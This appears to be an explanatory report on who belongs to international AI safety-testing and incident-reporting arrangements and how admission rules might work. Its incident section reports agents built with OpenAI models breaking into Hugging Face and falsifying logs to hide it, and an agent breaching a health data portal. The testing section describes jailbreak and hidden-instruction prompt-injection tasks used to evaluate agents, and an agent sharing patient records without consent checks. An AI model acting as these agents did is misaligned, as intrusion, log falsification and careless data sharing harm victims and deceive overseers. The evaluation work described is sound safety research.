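# Who should belong to shared AI safety-testing and incident-reporting arrangements

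## What do these arrangements share, and what does it mean to belong to one?

Shared AI safety-testing and incident-reporting arrangements are standing agreements under which governments, companies or both compare how they test advanced AI models, share their findings, and warn one another when an AI system causes serious harm. The oldest still running date from 2023 and 2024. By the end of 2026 there were at least six of some importance, including one still being planned. Some are open to anyone who will sign a text, while others admit only a handful of firms or governments. Membership often determines who sees confidential test results and who hears first about accidents, and it affects whether outsiders believe the participants' reports. The usual membership rules are a poor fit for the European Union, which holds only some of its member states' powers, and for companies whose own models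 are under test.

The models in question are frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their day, and the companies that train them are frontier developers. The boundary moves as better models appear. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), included "frontier" among the terms that governments had not agreed how to define. European Union law uses training computation as a proxy and puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train.

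An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what it will do for someone trying to misuse it. Evaluators decide what the test should measure, choose or build a set of tasks, run the model on them under stated conditions and score the output. A model that gets one attempt and no tools may fail a task that it would complete with ten attempts and a command line, so two competent teams can report quite different scores for the same model if they test it under different conditions.

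Governments do much of their testing through AI safety institutes, publicly funded technical bodies that test advanced models, research better testing methods and write guidance. Some now go by other names, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An institute generally needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before its release. According to CSIS, the director of the US institute said in 2024 that all the leading frontier developers had committed to work with it on such tests.

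An incident report is a notice that an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm, or has escaped its operator's control. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* recounts two recent cases. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

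There is no agreement on how serious an event must be before anyone has to report it. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told VOA that a likely trigger for using a possible channel between the United States and China would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but might well be too minor for Chan's.

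### From test methods to unreleased models

Participants in these arrangements can share five kinds of material, which differ greatly in how much damage a leak would do. Test methods are the least sensitive. They cover how to frame the question, which tasks to choose, how many attempts to allow and how to score the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which links institutes in nine countries and the European Union, has published guidance on test methods for outside evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guidance, which ranges from choosing benchmarks to keeping proper logs.

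Non-sensitive results come next, such as a model's overall score on a public benchmark. Governments and AI companies that signed the Paris Call, a declaration of November 2026, agreed to publish these results in a standard format and create a public repository for them (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

Incident alerts are more sensitive. An alert is a short, early incident report, sent while others can still protect themselves. It can embarrass the company involved or point other attackers to an unfixed security hole. Between rival states, it may also expose a weakness that one side would prefer to hide.

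Full results on dangerous capabilities include the tasks, the model's complete answers and any prompts that defeated its safeguards. Canada's institute, in a piece that AISI summarises, argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but practise "selective disclosure". They would withhold datasets on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, along with details of how to get past a model's refusals.

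Access to an unreleased model is the most sensitive of the five. A person with access can generate new dangerous results at will, and a competitor would learn what the developer is about to sell.

This ordering is rough. An alert about an unrepaired flaw may do more harm in the wrong hands than a page of test scores, and some methods depend on questions that evaluators must keep secret.

To test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, evaluators build a mock company network with several known weaknesses, instruct the model to reach a file on an inner server, and count how many of the necessary steps it completes. They can share the general design of this test with everyone. A university group or a small country's institute that copies it will produce scores that others can compare with their own, and may find mistakes in it. Admitting anyone who asks is therefore a good rule for sharing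 the design.

Now suppose a developer lends the evaluators an unreleased model with its refusals switched off, so that they can see the most it can do. Anyone who can send it instructions might be able to attack a real hospital with it instead of the mock company. The open rule would give any applicant an attack tool, and the developer would very likely stop lending models. A rule strict enough for the model, requiring vetted staff and secure computers, would make little sense for the test design, because it would exclude most of the people able to use and check it.

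The same test also produces material that falls between these two. Its overall score can probably be public, but the log of a successful run is a worked example of an attack, so the evaluators would want to know who would read it.

### Members, associates, observers and signatories

Degrees of belonging differ in what a participant may see, do and decide. The labels for them have no fixed legal meaning, and each arrangement's rules determine what a label allows. The definitions here describe these permissions.

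A member has full rights and duties. In the cyberattack example, a member would see the confidential logs, carry out its share of the testing, and have a say in how the test changes and who else may join. An associate does some of the work under some of the same obligations. It might run the test on its own computers and see the joint results, without having a full say in what the group tests next. An observer may attend meetings or receive some of the papers, but takes no part in decisions. It usually has few duties beyond keeping what it learns confidential.

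Signing a statement endorses its text, but may not give the signatory a seat on any body or access to non-public information. Italy and Germany signed the Seoul Statement, the Network's founding document, but neither was among the Network's initial members, according to CSIS. Attending a meeting is different from both signing and membership. The US Treasury secretary was at the gathering that produced the Paris Call, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but the United States did not sign it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

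Even the list of signatories can be hard to establish. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments, ten companies and four civil-society organisations. The Dutch copy, dated a day later, names nine governments, nine companies and no civil-society organisations. Its three extra governments (Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) all took part in the meeting, so the Dutch list may record attendance. They may equally have signed after the Canadian page was published, since the declaration remained open to new endorsements. The uncertainty has few practical consequences for a non-binding text, but it would matter a good deal if signing entitled a government to confidential results.

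Official titles can also mislead. The US institute's consortium had more than 200 organisations as "members" in 2024, and CSIS describes their role as contributing to guidance on topics such as testing environments and workforce skills. Helping to write guidance is very different from deciding which models the institute tests or seeing everything it finds, so most of these organisations look more like associates under the definitions above.

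A participant can hold different ranks for different material. For example, an arrangement could treat a government as a full member for test methods but as an observer, or an outsider, for unreleased models.

### The main arrangements at the end of 2026

Two of the six bodies in the table belong to the industry. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit set up by large AI developers, and its *Membership* page gives the entry criteria. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI was still a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, without government oversight, when The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on it in September 2026. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* sets out the functions under discussion.

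The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to establish a channel for AI incidents. In mid-November, commentators were still asking what would count as an incident and who would be the contacts on each side, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The last row covers the framework run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. Developers use it to report publicly on how they apply a code of conduct that the G7 countries drew up in their Hiroshima process.

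| Arrangement | Who takes part | What participants share | Published admission rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Institutes from nine countries and the European Union | Test methods and guidance | None in AISI's account |
| Paris Call | Six or nine governments, nine or ten companies, some civil society | Non-sensitive results; alerts under discussion | No criteria; open to new endorsements |
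| Frontier Model Forum | Large frontier developers | Good practice, research and safety information | Yes: capability, commitment to safety, willingness to contribute |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Standards for testing, incident reporting and auditors | None reported as of September 2026 |
| US–China incident channel | The two governments | Notices of AI incidents, so far undefined | None; a two-party agreement |
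| OECD reporting framework | Developers that volunteer | Public reports on risk management | No selection; developers volunteer |

### What a club should keep to itself

An arrangement is a club when its members can withhold its benefits from outsiders. Early warnings, full test results and access to models give outsiders a reason to join, so members can ask them for something in exchange, such as secure handling of what is shared or candour about their own failures. Guidance on the open web gives nobody a reason to join, since anyone can read it. Most arrangements are only partly clubs. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, has one mandate to identify best practices, which are useful to any developer that reads them, and another to facilitate information sharing, whose benefit depends on who takes part.

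Incident alerts are poorly suited to a members-only arrangement, because they are valuable when they reach someone who can still act on them, and that person is often an outsider. Hugging Face is not listed as a member of the Forum on either its membership page, which lists six companies, or its home page, which shows four. A warning shared only among those companies would not have reached it. Hugging Face has signed the Paris Call, but Australia, whose health portal suffered the other breach, is on neither published list of signatories. None of the arrangements in the table that deal with incidents includes both victims. Adding a recipient takes almost nothing away from the existing ones and might prevent the next break-in.

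Some secrecy may still be justified. A company that expects its alert to become a headline may delay sending it, and Triolo told VOA that the durability of a US–China channel would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Computer-security teams often send out a short, widely shared warning that says what to look for, but keep the technical details within a small group until someone has repaired the flaw. The Paris Call signatories propose to build on existing cybersecurity arrangements of this general kind, though so far they have agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism would help.

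If the tasks and logs from the cyberattack test appear online, attackers can study them. The test may also stop working, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web. A later model may have seen the answers, and a high score would then reflect memory as much as skill. Evaluators call this contamination, and it can happen without anyone meaning harm.

Secrecy makes safety testing less credible because outsiders cannot check what is withheld. Publishing the purpose and method while withholding the dangerous details, as Canada's institute recommends, restores some of that credibility. Outsiders can then judge whether the test was sensible, but not whether the evaluators ran it properly or reported everything they found. For that, someone outsiders have reason to trust must have access to the full results.

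## Who belongs to the governments' testing network, and how were they chosen?

The Network has had the same ten members since it began in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have never published a rule for choosing members. The only public records of how they came together are a declaration from a summit in Seoul, an announcement by two US cabinet secretaries and a short mission statement.

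### From Seoul to San Francisco

In May 2024 ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Statement. They wanted to "accelerate the advancement of the science of AI safety", but CSIS notes that they set no specific goals or mechanisms and only listed what cooperation "may include", such as coordinated research and jointly developed evaluations. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the Network at the same summit. In September she and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced its ten members: every signatory except Germany and Italy, plus Kenya, which had not signed.

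Nobody involved seems to have explained the swap in public. CSIS reports it without giving a reason, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) gave none in the mission statement it adopted in San Francisco on 21 November.

According to CSIS, France, Kenya and Australia had yet to launch institutes shortly before the San Francisco meeting. France had only a new evaluation programme run by two research bodies. The founders allowed for such cases by describing themselves as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices". So even if Germany and Italy lacked a suitable institute, that alone may not explain their absence. France also has its own seat alongside the European Commission, which weakens the guess that the Commission's seat made separate German and Italian ones unnecessary.

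The facts better support the idea that the founders wanted members from different parts of the world. Kenya is the only African member, and in the mission statement the founders promised to engage countries "in all regions of the world and at all levels of development". But they wrote this two months after the announcement about Kenya, so it could equally describe the reason for the choice or its result.

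The mission statement sets out four kinds of work: research, testing, shared ways of interpreting tests, and inclusion. The founders attached "as appropriate" or a similar phrase to each, so no member has to share anything. The only rank is "Network Member". The statement has no admission test, observer category or voting rule, and the main texts published since have not added any. The members may have private terms of reference, but an outside government cannot tell from the public documents what it would need to show, who would decide, or whether a single member could keep it out.

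The official lists show no sign of an expansion, though some secondary accounts mention one. AISI named the same ten members in July 2026, and Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues still counted ten that autumn in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

### A new name and a narrower job

The members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name when they met in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) presents this as a renewed focus on the science of measuring and evaluating AI. The United States had been the Network's first chair, and the United Kingdom now became its "Network Coordinator". UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) describes the coordinator's job for the year as leading the drafting of more detailed guidance, which sounds largely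 editorial. Neither role has published powers, and it is not clear how the members will choose the next coordinator.

The narrower mandate makes technical skill the natural qualification. A national measurement laboratory with no safety programme would fit the renamed Network at least as well as a ministry that is concerned about AI but does no testing. The case for admitting a country because its people are exposed to AI risks has probably weakened, since inclusion was one of the four founding priorities and the new description does not give it that status. These are inferences, since the members have not said who now qualifies, and no member lost its place when the name changed.

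Politics may also affect who belongs. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says the United States takes part because it wants technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". An institute could be excellent at measurement and still be unwelcome on those grounds. China, for example, is not a member. But this is one member's stated aim, and the other nine have not adopted it as a condition of entry.

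### Three rounds of joint testing

The members have published three joint exercises. The table covers only the work on languages from the second exercise, in which the United Kingdom also led a set of cybersecurity tests.

| | Pilot (November 2024) | Languages (February and June 2025) | Agents (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan | Singapore, United Kingdom |
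| Others that ran models | None named | Australia | Australia, France, South Korea, EU AI Office |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed agents; two unnamed models for hacking tasks |
| Languages | 14 in one of the tests | 10 | 9 |
| Material | Three benchmarks | 699 prompts in the full English set | 156 tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks |

Most of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The members could therefore test them without asking a developer for special access, and a leak would have done little harm.

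In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (2024), the pilot's three leads describe it as a proof of concept. The US institute ran a test in 14 languages, and the model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. According to Adan and colleagues, the leads credit the other members with "input" but do not name them.

The language exercise tested whether a model's safeguards hold up outside English. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine other languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Some prompts were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The others concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Singapore ran the prompts on both models using its own testing platform,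 Moonshot. Another model graded each answer as acceptable or not, and then people who knew the language graded the same answers. Where the two grades differed, the human grade was used. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems to see whether the computing environment affected the results.

One model averaged 85.1% acceptable answers and the other 73.7%, but Vij and colleagues do not say which was which. Other languages tended to score slightly lower than English, by no more than about 10 to 15%. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili (Swahili) at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% below the best of the other languages for one model and about 14% below for the other.

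The automated grader disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In the most common type of disagreement, the grader accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

In July 2025 the members moved on to testing AI agents. The United States did not take part, although the hacking tests used software from its institute. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which agents carried out tasks with simulated software tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, and to pass, the agent had to refuse them. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction, which it had to resist. The rest were harmless but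 easy to do carelessly, such as posting a file of tweets when one of them contains a password, and the agent had to do these safely or ask for clarification.

The larger agent, which is not open-weight, passed between 33% and 57% of tasks depending on the language, with a mean of 46%. The smaller, open-weight agent passed between 14% and 35%, with a mean of 23%. These scores are much lower than those in the language exercise, but they reflect competence as well as safety. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not get its tools to work, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed during execution. The results come from a single run, and a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks.

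Comparing languages is harder still, because one institute usually graded all the answers in a language, so apparent differences between languages may come from the graders. Thirteen of the fraud tasks contained a hidden instruction. Kenya's graders passed the larger agent on all 13 in Kiswahili and the smaller one on none. In Japan's figures, neither agent passed more than four of the 13 in English or three in Japanese. South Korea reported that neither agent successfully refused such tasks in Korean. The larger agent may be far more careful in Kiswahili, or the graders may have applied different standards. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that graders sometimes judged the same behaviour differently, and that some were readier than others to mark a task as impossible to assess. Having two institutes grade the same answers in each language would help show which explanation is right.

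In the other strand, the United Kingdom, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, changing one setting at a time to see which of an evaluator's choices affect the score. The choice of benchmark mattered most, and most other choices had little effect. Doubling a model's text limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) produced almost no extra successes. Removing a tool or rewording the prompt had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's results but not the other's, though Seah and colleagues reverse the two models in their closing summary.

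The testers also found faults in their own tests. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, and this alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Signs of a malfunctioning test environment appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have blamed the models for those failures. Findings like these are probably the most useful kind of result for a network of testers, and a country can produce them without having a frontier developer.

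### What Kenya and Singapore added

Singapore and Kenya had very different roles, though neither is home to a frontier developer. Singapore helped to lead all three exercises. In the two later ones, it ran the main language tests, wrote the graders' instructions and led the analysis. Kenya graded and analysed the Kiswahili answers in the language exercise. For the agent exercise, it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and built the simulated tools for them. France was the only other non-leading member to contribute new tasks.

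Kenya's tasks mentioned Safaricom, a Kenyan telecoms company, and M-Pesa, its mobile-payment service. Singapore's team replaced these with Airtel and Airtel Money for the Hindi version. A translator working from an American benchmark would have had no reason to think of mobile-payment fraud.

Kenya's graders also found problems that a single score would have hidden. On Kiswahili tasks, the smaller agent's output failed to stay in Kiswahili about a quarter of the time. It refused none of 29 malicious requests involving sensitive information. The larger agent agreed to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had consented. By Kenya's count, the automated graders disagreed with people on about 40% of the Kiswahili tasks. Across the exercise, the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so human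 graders were most needed in languages that few of the members' citizens speak.

Canada's work on Farsi shows why it helps to read the logs. When the user was harmless, both agents scored better in Farsi than in English, even if someone had planted a malicious instruction. The team found that the agents often failed to operate their tools in Farsi, and concluded that they were less able to follow the planted instruction, not more alert to it. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

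Still, members can test the languages of countries that don't belong to the Network. Singapore covered Hindi, although no Indian institute is a member, and Canada covered Farsi and Cantonese. Any rich institute can hire native speakers, but applying another country's laws and customs is harder. Canada's team translated the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether the model would infringe copyright in T. S. Eliot's poems, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so there was nothing left to infringe.

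Kenya's fraud tasks are the clearest example of a member contributing local knowledge that others would have struggled to supply. But there were only ten, and the main results combine them with the other fraud tasks, so it is hard to say how much they changed the findings.

Adan and colleagues examined whether Kenya could have run such an evaluation by itself. They used the reports to code which institutes designed the tests, which ran the models, and which only translated or graded in each exercise. They found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, and the scoring followed Singapore's framework. Between the language exercise and the agent exercise, Kenya gained more say over the content of the tests, but not over the equipment or the scoring rules. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access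 to the models and to lead at least one strand.

Neither Kenya nor Canada has any documented model runs, and Canada is a rich country, so money cannot be the whole explanation. Either country may have chosen to specialise, and official reports may describe the leads' work more fully than anyone else's. But the disparity is wide enough to make the single rank of "member" misleading. In the terms defined earlier, Kenya's documented work looks more like an associate's than a full member's, and without a published voting rule, outsiders cannot tell whether Kenya has an equal say in what the Network does next.

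### The guidance and the guests

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement on how to evaluate AI. Most are ordinary scientific practice. Evaluators should decide what to measure before they start, report their methods so others can repeat the work, state their uncertainty, and check the results for errors. The members also agreed that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, a point their own exercises support. They left five questions open, including how much evaluators should share and whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm.

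The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published the full guidance, *Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July. The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading. It recommends, for example, that they use roughly 70–80% of the questions to adjust their prompts and settings, and keep the other 20–30% unseen for the final score. Otherwise they may tune the set-up to the questions they report on. It also recommends checking automatic graders against human judgement on a representative sample, which both the language and agent exercises had shown to be necessary.

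The guidance does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, the special problems of testing agents, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, or how to interpret results. It also has no section on testing across languages. The members seem to have started where agreement was easiest, and any competent laboratory can now follow their advice without joining the network.

The United States continued to influence the content after the United Kingdom took over as coordinator. The guidance builds on a draft by NIST, which had said in February that the points of agreement reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. Other members addressed some of the open questions in separate papers, which AISI lists. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a complete AI product rather than the model inside it, France's about what to do first when time, access and money are short, and Canada's about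 disclosure. The list includes no paper from Kenya, although an institute with few resources might have been able to contribute on France's subject.

Companies and civil-society groups have attended the Network's gatherings without becoming members. Jackson (2024), in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, reports that AI developers, academics and civil-society leaders attended the launch. CAISI brought members together with industry and other technical organisations in San Diego, and industry leaders and civil-society groups attended the Seoul gathering in July 2026. The hosts have not made public how they choose these guests or which discussions the guests may join.

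The guests have still had some influence. UK AISI says the open questions of February came out of discussions between the members and the AI industry. One was how flexible a standard template for evaluation reports should be, and UK AISI records that "attendees", not just members, failed to agree on it. So companies whose models the institutes test have helped decide which questions about testing count as unsettled, without holding a seat or accepting any published duties.

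## What can an admission rule select for?

Germany signed the Seoul Statement in 2024 but did not get a seat in the Network that grew out of it. In June 2026 its National Security Council decided to set up an AI safety institute. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, infer from joint statements with Britain and France that the government wants the institute to join the Network. The Network has no published admission rule, so German officials cannot look up what they need to show. They could point to their engineers, their budget or their alliances, but a rule based on each of these would admit a different group of countries.

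### Skill, mandate and money

Technical capacity is an obvious criterion for admitting a testing body. Requiring it protects the quality of joint results and keeps weak members from slowing down strong ones. Headcounts and budgets are the easiest measures. CSIS found in 2024 that the more established institutes had about 20 to 30 staff and that budgets were typically around $10 million a year, with Britain far ahead at about $65 million. A practical exam would reveal more. Members could give the candidate an open-weight model and a test with a few planted faults, then see whether its staff reproduce the known score and find the faults. Universities and private evaluators could also pass, so technical capacity alone doesn't justify admitting only governments.

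A candidate could technically meet this rule by hiring a contractor for the examination. The United Arab Emirates announced a National AI Test and Validation Lab in May 2026. It runs on Cisco hardware and Open Innovation AI software, according to WAM's *UAE Cyber Security Council, Cisco, Open Innovation AI establish national AI test* (2026). Many good laboratories buy their equipment, but an examiner would want to know whether the government's own staff could explain a strange result without the supplier's help.

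Requiring each member to have a public institute with a legal mandate gives the others a lasting point of contact and someone to hold responsible if confidential material leaks. A statute, decree or budget line would count as proof. But the rule excludes private evaluators, however good, and is easy to satisfy with an announcement. India announced an institute in January 2025 and advertised for a director in May 2026 (Rudra Chaudhuri, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, Hindustan Times). In October an official said the institute had yet to be formally constituted (Ayush (2026), *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*). By then Cert-In, the government's computer emergency team, had already built test environments and was trying out models somewhat weaker than the frontier (Aryan (2026), *Cert-In operationalises AI war room to work on frontier AI models*). A rule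 requiring an institute could have admitted the new institute, which existed mainly on paper, and left out Cert-In, which was doing the testing.

An admission rule that requires only a "legal mandate" also leaves open whether being a regulator is a qualification or a problem. German interest groups wanted an institute clearly separate from regulators because they thought developers would cooperate with it more readily. The government gave the institute no regulatory powers, but built its core from two existing agencies, including the Federal Network Agency, which is due to become the main enforcer of the EU's AI Act in Germany (Rhein-Zeitung's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*). The EU's AI Office is a regulator and already represents the Union in the Network.

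Requiring members to contribute staff or money discourages free riding and is the easiest criterion to measure. CSIS goes further, proposing that members that invest more get a greater say in the Network's direction. Such rules favour rich countries. Kenya's AI strategy needs about 152 billion shillings over five years, but the 2026/27 budget has no dedicated allocation for it, according to Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* (2026). Kenya's graders and fraud tasks would count as a contribution only if the rule accepted work in kind.

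An applicant could formally meet the rule by making pledges it never fulfils or by sending junior staff who come mainly to learn. A richer member could also pay another member's share. Britain already finances the drafting of Kenya's AI policy (iAfrica's *Kenya Launches AI, Emerging Technologies Committee to Draft National Policy*). This is ordinary aid, and nothing suggests that Kenya takes instructions in return. But if voting power depended on financial contributions, other members would have reason to ask whether the sponsor controlled the sponsored member's vote.

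### A developer at home

Admitting governments with a frontier developer on their territory increases an arrangement's reach, because they can pass laws that bind the company and may be able to get its models for testing. An admission rule could identify these governments by the computation behind a country's largest models, the number of advanced chips in its data centres, or the location of company headquarters, and a country can qualify on one measure but not another. India had more than 45,000 graphics processors in a shared public scheme by June 2026, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026), but remained heavily dependent on foreign models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, yet The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes Britain as home to no major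 developer, presumably because DeepMind's owner is American.

The answers also change quickly. The UAE's state-backed Technology Innovation Institute first competed at the frontier and then turned to smaller, specialised models, as its overseer Faisal Al Bannai explained in Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026). It is unclear whether the UAE would then lose its seat. India may be moving the other way. The Bengaluru company Sarvam has built a 105-billion-parameter model and, with government support, is working towards one about ten times as large.

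Hosting is the easiest way to formally qualify. A country can fill a foreign-controlled data centre with chips, or adapt somebody else's open-weight model and give it a national name. Sarvam also sells access to Chinese and American open-weight models. Aryan (2026), in *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission*, reports that the Indian government considers this a separate business from building its own models. An admissions committee would also need to distinguish hosting models from building them.

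Britain is the best evidence against requiring members to have a domestic AI developer. Its institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with foreign companies, and it has led or helped lead much of the Network's work.

### Secrets, allies and promises

Developers will lend unreleased models only to people who can keep them secure. Members could ask candidates for vetted staff and isolated computers, and could pay outsiders to try to break in. The attempted break-in is a more useful check than a security certificate, which may show little more than that someone wrote the right policies. Even a candidate that passes honestly has shown only that it can keep secrets from third parties, and it might still use them itself. China's government could well pass a strict test of secure handling, but that would not reassure people who worry about what China would do with the material.

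An admission rule can select for shared political values or alliance membership, as a rough forecast of how a government will behave once it holds something sensitive. Treaties and signatures are easy to count, but a government can sign without committing to much. Political alignment may also get a country into joint initiatives without giving it access to restricted models. India joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative, at the AI summit it hosted in 2026. By July, its agencies had lost access to Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, after the United States limited access by foreign persons. In November, India and Australia joined eight other countries in a US-led declaration on protecting the technologies, infrastructure and supply chains behind AI (IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced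 tech* (2026)).

A record of keeping commitments is probably a better predictor, since it rests on behaviour. Members could check whether a candidate delivered promised work, respected confidentiality and admitted its own mistakes. But newcomers have little record, so a rule based on past conduct favours incumbents. It also rewards promises that are easy to keep. In Seoul, Germany undertook to support the development of safety institutes, with no deadline, and founded its own two years later, so it is hard to say whether it kept its promise late.

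### A seat for each region

Regional balance helps the group cover languages and kinds of harm that it would otherwise miss, and it gives countries outside the group more reason to accept the results. An arrangement could reserve seats by region or set a minimum number of languages that its members must together cover. Reserving seats by region favours Kenya, India and the UAE, and gives Germany the lowest priority because Europe already has three seats.

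The weak point of a quota is that a seat may add one country's view and be mistaken for a continent's. Kenya has diplomatic standing on AI. It led the push at the UN Environment Assembly in December 2025 for a resolution linking AI governance with environmental sustainability (The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*), and in September 2026 it was working on an AI safety declaration with Australia, Britain and others (Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026)). But two American cabinet secretaries announced its seat in the Network, and African governments did not elect it to speak for them. In OECD's *Safer together*, The Future Society, a policy organisation, suggests as a remedy that neighbouring countries could share a regional institute, with the EU's seat as the model.

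### Six candidates, eight criteria

The table applies the criteria to three outsiders that might seek to join, two current members, and China. The row on alliances is based on closeness to the United States and its allies, because the United States convened the founders.

| Criterion | Germany | India | UAE | Kenya | China | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical capacity | Growing; draws on two agencies | Partial; Cert-In test environments | Partial; lab for deployed systems | Partial; grading and task design | Probably high | Yes; ran models in 2025 |
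| Public institute | Yes; legal form unsettled | Announced, not constituted by October | Yes; certifies AI systems | Only a proposed AI commissioner | Comparable bodies in 2024 | Yes; also a regulator |
| Frontier developer or computing power | No frontier developer | Over 45,000 processors; models below the frontier | Developer now favours smaller models | No | Yes | No frontier developer in the EU |
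| Protection of secrets | Likely; cybersecurity agency involved | Unclear; agencies briefly had Mythos | Unclear | Unclear | Likely, but for whose benefit? | Unclear |
| Alliance | Yes | Signed US-led declaration | American firm helped build its lab | British aid for AI policy | No | Broadly |
| Record | Two years from Seoul to an institute | Institute long delayed | None in joint testing | Worked on two exercises | None in the Network | Worked on agent exercise |
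| Staff or money | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly in kind | Yes | About 50 safety staff expected in 2024 |
| Regional balance | Adds little | Adds South Asia | Adds the Middle East | Only African member | Adds little by region | Adds little |

Several entries simplify arrangements that are still changing. Germany's institute started work in Berlin at the end of August, according to *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026), but it is still a virtual body without a permanent location. Pralle and colleagues also find its scope unsettled, because the original decision seems to concern mainly cybersecurity while later announcements point to something broader. The UAE's lab tests systems that local organisations want to use, which is a different job from testing an unreleased frontier model.

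Kenya's AI policy was still a draft in September (The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*). The European Commission has a seat and a sizeable staff, but in June the EU was still looking for frontier models to test for cybersecurity risks, and no success had been officially announced, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*.

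China has the strongest developers of the six. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

None of the eight criteria on its own produces the Network's membership list. Selecting for skill would admit private evaluators and raise doubts about Kenya and Canada, which have no documented model runs. Requiring a working institute would now admit Germany, but would have excluded France, Kenya and Australia at the start. Requiring a domestic frontier developer would admit China and the United States, but few if any of the other members. Alliance does not explain why Germany and Italy are left out, and regional balance does not explain why Europe has three seats while South Asia, Latin America and the Middle East have none. The list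 looks like a compromise among several aims, or the result of who was working with whom in 2024.

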